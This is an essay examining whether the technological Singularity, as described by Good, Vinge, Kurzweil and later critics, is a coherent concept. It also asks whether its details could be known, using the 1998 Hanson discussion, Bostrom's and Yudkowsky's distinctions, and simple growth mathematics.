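# Critiques of the Singularity as a prediction: whether the concept is coherent and whether its details can be known

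## What the Singularity is said to be

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by technology. Most people who predict it expect the break to follow the creation of minds smarter than human ones, and many of them add that nobody living before it can imagine what comes after. The capital letter distinguishes this event from the singularities of mathematics and physics, after which it is named. The idea appeared nearly seventy years ago in an obituary in a mathematics journal. It then spread through a statistician's essay and much science fiction to popular books and the speeches of technology executives, several of whom declared in 2026 that the event had begun.

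Much of the criticism of the Singularity holds that machines will not become as capable as predicted, or not as soon. Other critics ask whether the people who predict it have described anything definite, and whether they could know what they claim to know. Judging these criticisms requires knowing the main versions of the idea in some detail, since they differ more than the shared name suggests.

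### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technological progress in a tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these trends made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", after which its life could not go on in the familiar form. In this one-sentence account, he did not say which of the two men chose the word or what would happen at the singularity, and he did not mention smarter machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men knew the term, but nothing in the obituary shows that either of them meant it in the mathematical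 sense.

A few lines later Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the course of the Second World War turned out right, but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war did not happen.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied what the remark lacks, which is a mechanism. His argument takes up only a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later spelled out a step that Good had left implicit (step 4 below), and with that addition it runs as follows:

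1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human being can.
4. If human beings designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it is itself one of the machines that human beings can design. It can therefore design something better than itself.
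5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.
6. If each machine does what it is capable of, a runaway follows, which Good called an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence falls far behind.
7. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

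The "if" in step 6 is a substantial condition. Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean anything that might stop intelligent systems from exercising their ability to build better ones, and he lists disasters, disinclination and deliberate prevention. He also notes that the argument requires intelligence to be measurable and comparable between systems, which he provisionally assumes. The steps do not fix the size of each improvement, so a line of machines in which every model beats the last by a smaller and smaller margin would satisfy step 5 even if the later models were never much more intelligent than the first. The argument for an explosion therefore needs another premise about how large the gains are and how quickly they come.

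Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In his abstract, he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he hoped to explain part of its behaviour with a theory of how the brain works. He would not predict how its successors would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" So Good was confident about how the process runs but declined to say what it would produce. Later writers held both attitudes more strongly.

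### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Chalmers credits that piece with introducing the term. Vinge argued in it that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition that he likened to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

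He then put the idea into fiction. The characters of his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) wait out a stretch of time inside sealed devices and emerge to find the Earth empty of people. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) recounts how they work out from what remains that innovations that once took years had come to take months and then days, after which the record stops. They call whatever happened next the Singularity, meaning a place where "extrapolation breaks down" and only new models, too hard for human intelligence, would work. The plot skips the event itself, which SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists as one of several ways authors avoid portraying minds they regard as incomprehensible.

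Vinge gave the full statement a decade after the *Omni* piece, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, whose "precise cause" would be the creation by technology of "entities with greater than human intelligence". He listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

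Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that smarter minds would bring a break, not just quicker progress. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection lets them, because they can test a solution only by living or dying by it. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such tests at far higher speeds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and they could create still smarter minds on a shorter timescale. Superhuman minds are central to Vinge's argument. Without them, he wrote, there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

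Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from ours in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

In the paper's famous image, writers of "hard" science fiction, who seriously try to work out what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their "most diligent extrapolations resulted in the unknowable". Vinge defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new ...". He also asked what would happen a month or two after it, and could offer only analogies. He was blunter in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's collection of old predictions, where he said the name fits because things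 are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Yet Vinge described both the approach to the Singularity and what might follow it. Before it, he expected automation to take over higher and higher kinds of work, and radical ideas to spread ever faster. After it, he expected networks of extremely high bandwidth, and minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self might be copied and merged, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He called these "essential features" of the Singularity. He offers them as guesses, but one would not expect them from someone who took the word "unknowable" literally.

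This version drew the most organised early criticism. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them.

### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience and also changed it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolates from measurements of technological progress. He argues that information technologies improve exponentially, by a roughly constant factor per period, because each advance helps produce the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

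In the predicted sequence, machines match the range of human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, then gain access to their own design and improve it in ever quicker cycles. The Singularity is the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. Kurzweil predicted that this would happen in 2045.

This picture differs from Vinge's in two ways. First, the book's opening chapter, the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology, and Kurzweil expects the resulting civilisation still to be human. Second, he writes that growth stays finite throughout, with "no discontinuity, no rupture". The curve just becomes so steep that it looks like a break to people who have not enhanced themselves, and he expects those who merge with the machines to keep up.

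In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, Kurzweil still expects the event around 2045, the date he gave nineteen years earlier. He describes it as the expansion of human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He says the result will be so profound that it is "difficult to comprehend", but he expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt as the transition happens.

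Kurzweil concedes in the 2005 book that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will succeed, but he thinks the overall power of information technology can be predicted decades ahead. He compares it to a gas, which follows reliable laws as a whole even though the path of a single molecule is hopeless to predict. If the comparison holds, it supports forecasts of a total, such as how much computation a dollar will buy. It gives less support to the many specific forecasts Kurzweil also makes, such as nanorobots in the bloodstream and a final epoch in which intelligence spreads out from the Earth and reorganises the matter of the universe for computation.

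### The two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. The usual example, which Kurzweil also uses, is 1/x. At x = 0.1 its value is 10, at x = 0.001 it is 1,000, and as x shrinks towards zero the value grows without limit. At x = 0 the function is undefined because division by zero has no meaning.

The other image comes from black holes, which form when very massive stars collapse. A surface called the event horizon surrounds each black hole. Not even light can escape from inside it, so an outside observer cannot learn what happens there. According to theory, the centre contains a point of infinite density, which physicists call the singularity. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" would break down at the singularity.

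The horizon of a black hole limits what an observer can see, whereas at the centre the theory itself breaks down. People who write about the technological Singularity switch rather freely between the two comparisons. Vinge compared it to the centre in 1983. Kurzweil compared it to the horizon in 2005 and to the centre in 2024, when he stressed that this was a metaphor for our inability to comprehend the change and that no rate of change would actually become infinite.

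### The puzzle

Kurzweil's use of the horizon in 2005 shows the difficulty clearly, because he presents the Singularity as an event nobody can picture and yet writes a long book about it. He asks how people with limited biological brains could imagine what a civilisation with trillions of times their intelligence will think and do. He answers that physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without going inside one, and that present-day thinking is likewise powerful enough to yield "meaningful insights" into the Singularity.

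The defenders say what sort of event the Singularity is, what will cause it, and that it will matter more than almost anything else in history. They also say that its particular course and contents are impossible to imagine in detail. Is it reasonable to claim to know its nature and cause but not its details, or does not knowing the details undermine the claim to know the rest?

Vinge's description of the world after the Singularity is not obviously contradictory, but "completely unknowable" is too strong if taken literally, because someone who knew nothing about that world could not know that it differs radically from the one before it. He probably meant that a great deal about it is unknowable, but not everything. That still leaves open how much can be known, and what justifies separating the knowable from the unknowable in that way.

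Discussions of the Singularity tend to mix three questions. The first is whether the concept is coherent: whether "the Singularity" picks out a single kind of event, given that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each centre it on something different, and whether the claims made about that event can all be true together. The second is whether anybody could know the details in advance. The details may be unknowable even if the concept is coherent, just as the idea of next century's best-loved song is clear although nobody knows its tune. The third is whether the prediction can be tested, and ignorance of the details does not settle this either way. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has a definite end even if nobody can foresee the details, whereas a forecast with no date and no agreed signs could survive any evidence.

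A person can question the concept of the Singularity without doubting that AI will become very powerful. Chalmers's version of Good's argument concludes that there will be superintelligence, meaning machines as far beyond the cleverest human being as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for it. His premises don't include a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. A reader could accept all of them, and expect the machines much sooner than he did, while thinking that "the Singularity" is a muddled name for what is coming. Someone can also reject the forecast without finding anything wrong with the concept, for example because they are persuaded by Roger Penrose's philosophical arguments against thinking machines. In 1993 Vinge took these arguments and John Searle's seriously, and allowed that if they were right the Singularity might never happen.

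## Whether the definitions describe one event

Good wrote about machines that design better machines, Vinge about a limit on what people can foresee, and Kurzweil about accelerating technological progress. If all three came together, it would not matter which one was called the Singularity. But they could come separately, and people who had used the same word for years might then disagree about whether what they predicted had happened.

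### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, which More and Vita-More (2013) later reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He complained that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that some authors meant different things on different occasions. He separated three claims and named them:

- Verticality: at some point in time, technological development becomes extremely fast.
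- Superintelligence: people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: there is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics.

Verticality concerns a rate of change, Superintelligence a kind of mind, and Unpredictability what observers can know. None follows from another by definition, so anyone who links them needs an argument about how the world works. Bostrom's wording of Superintelligence is narrower than Vinge's idea, because Vinge allowed for enhanced human brains as well as machines.

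Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims but could not tell whether Vinge meant all three as part of the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence come true and Unpredictability does not, the definition determines whether there was no singularity or there was one whose nature Vinge got wrong. Bostrom called this a "purely verbal question", but he thought people should settle it so that they would not talk past one another.

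### When the claims come apart

Bostrom would not call fast progress without superhuman minds a singularity. His example is mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules. If it came before superintelligence, he would expect very fast progress by today's standards, but someone would still have to solve huge design problems, and several years would probably pass before nanotechnology made most things. Vinge agreed in his reply to the commentators. He thought that the tools and the design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off.

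Others seem to have counted differently. After Vinge's reply, the commentators and other interested people argued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hanson quotes one participant, John Clark, who treated both nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as paths to the singularity and said that one path is enough. Kurzweil is harder to place because his definition (progress too fast for unenhanced humans to follow), taken strictly, could be met without any superhuman mind, though he does not expect that.

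Superhuman minds might appear but change the world slowly. The philosopher Max More predicted something like this in his comment for Hanson. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge would have called the same course of events a Singularity. In his reply to Bostrom, he described Verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. In a later post, he distinguished a hard (very fast) takeoff from a soft (gradual) one and counted both as singularities. More and Vinge could therefore agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether the Singularity had happened.

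"Slow" can also describe the rise in intelligence, not only its effects. Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence up to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. By that definition, a rapid rise in machine intelligence to that level would count even if its economic effects took decades to appear, but a gradual rise would not.

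Superintelligence does not require acceleration. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows this with a simple model in his chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*. In the model, human intelligence stays fixed at X, while machine intelligence starts at a and grows by the same amount b every year. However small b is, the machines pass human level after (X − a)/b years. Because people are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence far below their own, they may see almost no progress for a long time and then what looks like a jump. Sandberg includes this "linear takeover" among the models of the Singularity.

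Damien Sullivan, another participant in the email discussion, thought that by some definitions the event had already happened. He observed that companies build airliners that no single person fully understands, so organisations already act as superhuman minds. He also pointed out that human beings might one day merge into an inhuman "soup of thinking abilities", a world in which no science-fiction writer could set a story, while an economist measured "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Vinge recalled a similar remark from an AI conference in 1982, where a man in the audience thought that one of Vinge's scenarios, a global organism made up of people and their machines, had happened centuries before.

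The remaining case is the one Bostrom asked about, in which superhuman minds bring very fast change and people can foresee much of the result. He thought this quite possible, since the values of such minds might tell us much about the world they would make. He still called it a "singularity" and regretted that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature. Kurzweil would presumably agree, since he extends his curves past the event. But Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes inherent unpredictability as the fourth element of its definition. Under a strict reading of such a definition, if superhuman machines rebuilt the Earth in a month but somebody had forecast the outcome, no Singularity would have occurred. That seems strange, and it is some reason to treat Unpredictability as a claim about the Singularity that may be false, rather than as part of the word's meaning.

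Bostrom is right that nothing about the future depends on the choice of definition, and one could describe each of these cases completely without the word "Singularity". But the ambiguity can do harm, because people can use evidence for one claim to support another. Sandberg says that historical data on the pace of change can support or undermine the idea that a large, long-running process is speeding up, but he doubts that such data can show much about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Someone who takes a chart of falling computer prices as evidence for "the Singularity", and then concludes that life after 2045 is unknowable, is using evidence about the pace of change to support a claim about a prediction horizon.

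Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature. Seven of them are accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence, the prediction horizon, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, a shift to a new form of organisation, and a crisis caused by growing complexity. Some writers have also used "singularity" for the inflexion point of a growth curve, where change stops speeding up and begins to slow down. The word can also mean a point at which the rate of progress becomes infinite, though Sandberg thinks that few people, if any, find this plausible. These last two meanings conflict, because a single quantity cannot reach both points at the same moment.

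### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had taken part in the 1998 discussion, distinguished three lines of argument on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), whereas Bostrom had distinguished three features that an event might have. Yudkowsky gave each argument a modest version, which he called the core claim, and a bold version, which he called the strong claim.

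| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. The recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
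| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology. If technology can improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots upwards until it meets physical limits. |

Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate of Accelerating Change, Vinge of the Event Horizon, and Good and himself of the Intelligence Explosion.

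The last of these strong claims depends heavily on the phrase "more than one". Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 others of the same size, the first yields 0.9 more, those yield 0.81, and so on, for a total of only ten improvements, including the first. If the average is 1.1, every round is larger than the one before, and the fiftieth contains more than a hundred improvements for each one at the start. The strong claim thus adds a premise about how much each improvement contributes to the next, which Good's argument lacked. The core claim requires only that there be a loop, which could be weak.

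Believing one of the core claims makes the others easier to believe, though a person could accept one and reject the others. If technological change feeds on itself, technology that can improve on human intelligence may arrive sooner than people expect. The improved minds can then speed up technology further. A world shaped by minds of a new kind is also likely to be stranger than one in which people only have better gadgets.

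The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of chips doubles every couple of years. Counting from 2007, when he wrote, a doubling every two years gives 46 doublings by 2099, so computers would then be about 70 trillion times as powerful. Suppose that smarter-than-human AI arrives well before 2099. From then on, the forecast is a prediction about what superhuman engineers will do, and the strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such prediction. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the number is wrong. Moore's law describes engineers who think at the speed of human neurons, whereas the new engineers would think at the speed of transistors or something faster, so they would not keep taking two years for each doubling.

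The Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion also conflict with each other. The Intelligence Explosion predicts that superhuman minds will go on improving themselves until they reach physical limits, but nobody could justify that prediction if their behaviour were absolutely unpredictable, as the Event Horizon claims. Someone could sensibly reply that an observer can foresee the direction of a process without foreseeing its details, but this means dropping the word "absolutely" and defending something close to the core claim.

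Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three schools together into "Singularity paste". His criticism applies to anyone who uses a smooth curve to predict an exact date for the event, expects a sudden explosion on that date, and adds that nothing can be known about what follows. It doesn't apply to someone who holds only the core claims, or only one of the three strong claims.

### Vinge under questioning

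Vinge's version is the one that Yudkowsky regards as the original meaning of the word, and in 1998 Hanson tried to get Vinge to say exactly what it was. Vinge noticed that the commentators' most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He opened his reply by reducing his position to two statements:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence appears to be a "plausible eventuality".
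2. The existence of superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

Vinge called the second statement a "mild form" of his claim about unknowability and thought it very credible. He said his intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose unconscious processes gave it extraordinarily good intuition.

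In a post of 7 September, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object to the new wording. He thought the remaining disagreement was about time. Most thoughtful people, he believed, would grant that superhuman AI might well appear within a billion years, and that we would find its world very hard to imagine. He considered Vinge's view radical because Vinge suggested that the machines would come within a few decades and then transform the world within a few years.

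Vinge based his claim about speed on an analogy with evolution, in which faster testing of solutions brings faster progress. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with processor speed, and he made two objections. First, progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years ending about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, progress had not sped up much over the last century, even though computers had become vastly faster. Hal Finney, another participant, answered that computers might have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference yet, and that this could change within decades. Hanson replied that even if total computing power is what counts, and it keeps growing at its present rate after it dominates the economy, the result is a doubling about every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough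 for Vinge's scenario. It would still be far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so the disagreement was over how extreme the change would be.

On 16 September Vinge repeated his two statements and added that they left the form of the post-human world entirely open. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but that they were not part of the concept and Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

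Vinge clarified his definition more than he retreated from it. His 1993 paper had already made superhuman intelligence the precise cause of the change, and he did not alter this afterwards. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) still treats creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans as the essential development. But he did retreat on what people can know. "Completely unknowable" is an absolute claim, whereas "less understandable" is a comparison that almost anyone who believes in superhuman minds could accept. He also defended the mild claim while still leaning towards the strong one, which is awkward because a critic who refutes the strong claim can always be told that Vinge only needs the mild one.

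Hanson's summary is still a little unfair. The spread of railways was a big change, but the people who lived through it could understand how it worked. In his second statement, Vinge claimed that people would understand the changes less well, not just that the changes would be big. Vinge also elaborated somewhat in the message that led Hanson to give up. He ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity at all because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. But he did not supply a model specific enough for an economist to check, which was what Hanson had been asking for.

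### A common core or a family of hypotheses

The problem Hanson had with one author is greater across the literature. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes how the Sapience Project, a London think tank, spent years studying the arguments against the Singularity and found it unclear what the critics were attacking. Accounts of the Singularity disagreed about its causes, consequences and timescale, and about whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human being. They also disagreed about whether the Singularity was an event or a period, and whether there had been others like it. Eden writes that this lack of consensus on basic questions "casts doubt" on whether the notion is coherent.

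Disagreement alone does not make a concept incoherent. Historians disagree about why and when the Roman Empire fell in the West, and whether "fall" is the right word for something so gradual, but they are still discussing the same centuries, because those centuries happened and left records. The Singularity has not happened, so it can be identified only by description. When two people describe it differently, nothing else shows that they mean the same event.

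Eden answers this doubt by concluding that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The word "careful" makes this hard to test, since one could always dismiss an account that lacks a feature as careless. Kurzweil, whom Eden cites as a source for the idea, explicitly denies that there will be a discontinuity. Eden can include him only by using "discontinuity" loosely, to mean a turning point in history that might last a few hours or several decades. Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the coming step more important than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. Eden presents this as a powerful argument against the Singularity, but someone with a different definition could as easily count Chaisson among the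 believers.

Even where the three features are present, Eden finds that the term covers two very different scenarios. In one, people build superintelligent machines, which could become one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people amplify their own intelligence and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. He thinks confusing the two has done much to discredit the whole debate. This ambiguity is surely a bigger problem than any doubt about how steep the curve will be for anyone deciding whether to welcome the Singularity or try to prevent it.

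A better defence, which does not need a common core, is that "the Singularity" is a loose label for a family of related hypotheses, each of which can be clear even if the label is not. Yudkowsky (1998) came close to this in a message headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. He thought that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check for flaws, and that to debate it, people had to turn it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge, such as how long computing would keep improving or how a particular AI design would develop once it could modify itself. Chalmers's definition meets this demand fairly well, because one can ask whether each generation of machines produced a more intelligent successor, and how quickly. Sandberg's linear takeover does too, since a single equation describes it.

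Hanson resisted this approach. He told Yudkowsky that he had asked about Vinge's concept in particular to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky later replied that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", which he thought Vinge had noticed rather than invented. But this assumes that there is only one thing to notice. If several different futures could each deserve the name, we cannot use facts about the Earth to determine which one a speaker means.

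The family defence therefore defends the hypotheses as separate claims. It answers the charge that the whole subject is confused, and it weakens the case for abandoning the word "Singularity". But it also means that support for one hypothesis doesn't automatically count as support for the others, and that a claim like "the Singularity will come by 2045" has no definite meaning until the speaker says which hypothesis they mean.

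## Whether "singularity" is meant literally

Taken literally, the name implies that some quantity becomes infinite at a definite date, which is the meaning on Sandberg's list that almost nobody defends. But the mathematical meaning keeps coming back, both in arguments for the event and in arguments against it. In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument that tries to turn this ambiguity against the whole idea. Its targets are the claims that a technological singularity will probably happen soon, and that people ought to act now so that it benefits humanity or at least does no harm. Both claims rely on the concept of a singularity, so the argument starts from the kinds of meaning the concept could have:

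1. The concept has a literal sense, or it has a metaphorical sense, or it is nonsense.
2. If the sense is literal, the Singularity is an artefact of mathematics, which turns up in theories but probably never in nature.
3. If the sense is metaphorical, the prediction is underdetermined by the data, meaning that the same evidence fits a rival hypothesis equally well.
4. If the concept is nonsense, both claims are meaningless.

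So if "singularity" is meant literally, it is an artefact; if it is meant metaphorically, the evidence does not favour it; and if it is meant in neither way, the people who predict it are saying nothing. The argument for this trilemma is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The charge of nonsense, which leads to a proposal to drop the concept, matters only if the objections to the literal and metaphorical readings both hold. Those two objections depend on fairly simple mathematics of growth.

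### How a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date

Suppose a quantity x grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its own size, so that dx/dt = x. If x starts at 1, it reaches about 2.7 at t = 1 and about 22,000 at t = 10. x becomes enormous, but it has a definite value at every date.

Now suppose that x grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that dx/dt = x², and again starts at 1. Dividing both sides by x² gives (1/x²) dx/dt = 1. The left-hand side is the rate of change of −1/x, so −1/x rises by exactly 1 per unit of time. It starts at −1, which means that −1/x = t − 1, and therefore

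x = 1/(1 − t).

If x = 1/(1 − t), then x is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, and 1,000 at t = 0.999. At t = 1 it has no value, because the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. It differs from exponential growth because the percentage growth rate rises with x, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from t = 0, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit.

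Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a standard equation in which knowledge, X, grows at a rate proportional to X raised to some power φ. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly more than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, so squaring (φ = 2) is not required. With a starting value of 1, a constant of 1 and φ = 1.1, that date is t = 10. Some economists who use such equations reject any value of φ above 1 because they hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible.

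The computer scientist Toby Walsh applies the distinction to the Singularity. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, contrasts 1/(1 − t) with 2^t and points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, so their technological singularity is not a mathematical one. He calls this a quibble, and adds another, which is that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the scale. Someone who measured intelligence by its logarithm would see the same progress as a straight line. (A logarithmic scale would not get rid of a true singularity, because the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) also has no value at t = 1.)

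In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. He granted that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. When the commentator Peter McCluskey suggested renaming the event "the transcendence", Vinge liked the idea but worried about its religious overtones. He had been attracted to "singularity" by its use in general relativity, where it means a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over.

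If Vinge rejects the literal sense and Kurzweil says that his growth rates stay finite, it is not obvious to whom the literal horn of the trilemma applies. The trilemma's author answers that people need not adopt the literal sense openly, as long as some of them tend to slide into it. Kurzweil is said to do so by accident, because the curve that best fits one of his charts is a hyperbola with a singularity in 2029. This may show that Kurzweil misdescribed his chart. But if some writers tend to confuse the two senses, that is a reason to correct them, and it does not count against the claim when made by someone who keeps the senses apart.

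### The speed explosion

One argument for the Singularity does lead to a literal infinity. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, set it out in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a very short version in a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion", to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. The argument assumes that doubling the speed of computers always takes two years of work as the designers experience it. For human designers, that means two calendar years. But suppose the designers are programs as capable as people, running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one calendar year, the third six months, and so on.

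The total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …. Halving every term gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the original series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2 and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings would be over within four years. After n doublings, the speed is 2ⁿ times the original and t = 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, so the speed at the end of each cycle is 4/(4 − t) times the original. This is the hyperbola from before, with its singularity at four years instead of one.

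Chalmers adds that each new machine might also be 10% more intelligent than the last, in which case intelligence too would pass every finite level within four years. He says this process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'", but that the laws of physics rule it out.

A small change to the assumptions removes the infinity. Suppose that no design cycle can take less than 0.1 year, or about five weeks, because making and testing new chips takes time. The first five cycles take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, a total of 3.875 years, and leave the machines 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would have taken 0.0625 years, so the minimum applies, and it and every later cycle take 0.1 year. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in the original argument, the machines are 64 times as fast as at the start, and their speed remains finite at every later date.

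The minimum cycle time keeps the machines' speed from becoming infinite, but growth is still explosive. With ten doublings a year, speed grows by a factor of 1,024 each year, so one year after the fifth cycle the machines are about 33,000 times as fast as at the start.

To rule out the explosion as well, a critic needs a much longer minimum or a limit on what each cycle achieves. Walsh suggests a limit on what each cycle achieves. Good's argument allows each improvement to be smaller than the last, and Walsh gives a numerical example. If each generation of machines improves by only half as much as the one before, a system can improve itself forever without ever more than doubling its intelligence. Starting from 1, gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, for a total of 2. Here the improvements themselves shrink, rather than the times between them as in the speed explosion. Walsh thought that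 AI systems had so far shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at first and great difficulty afterwards. But that is evidence about how people improve AI, and the pattern may not hold for machines that improve themselves.

### The resistive term

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made a general objection of this kind in the first comment of the 1998 discussion. He held that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is a part of an equation that opposes change, as friction opposes motion. The minimum cycle time plays the same role in the speed explosion.

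As mathematics, Benford's remark is true only of some resistive terms. The equation dx/dt = x², starting from x = 1, reaches a singularity at t = 1. Subtracting x/2 to represent friction only delays the singularity to about t = 1.39, because x² grows faster than x/2. Subtracting x³/1000 instead prevents it, because this term eventually catches up with x², and x levels off at 1,000. To prevent a singularity, then, the resistance has to grow faster than whatever drives the growth. Even then the curve can be extremely steep. In this example x passes 500 at about t = 1.005, almost exactly when the frictionless version would have become infinite.

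Benford himself had practical obstacles in mind. He argued that nothing works perfectly, that glitches and power failures would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead, and that the group would still have to protect its physical needs against the people it had left behind. He concluded that most of humanity would not take part. Michael Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*, replied that a superintelligence might find ways round the obstacles, and that interruptions might be only temporary. He also took from Benford's comment the useful point that the change could be quick for an individual and slow for a large group, so each timescale needs its own argument. Vinge wondered what form the resistance would take, and suspected that some barriers that now look immovable are just misconceptions.

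The disagreement between Benford and Nielsen fits the equations quite well. Nielsen is in effect proposing that the resistance does not keep pace as the machines improve. Neither offered evidence about this, and a general belief in friction does not show whether he is right.

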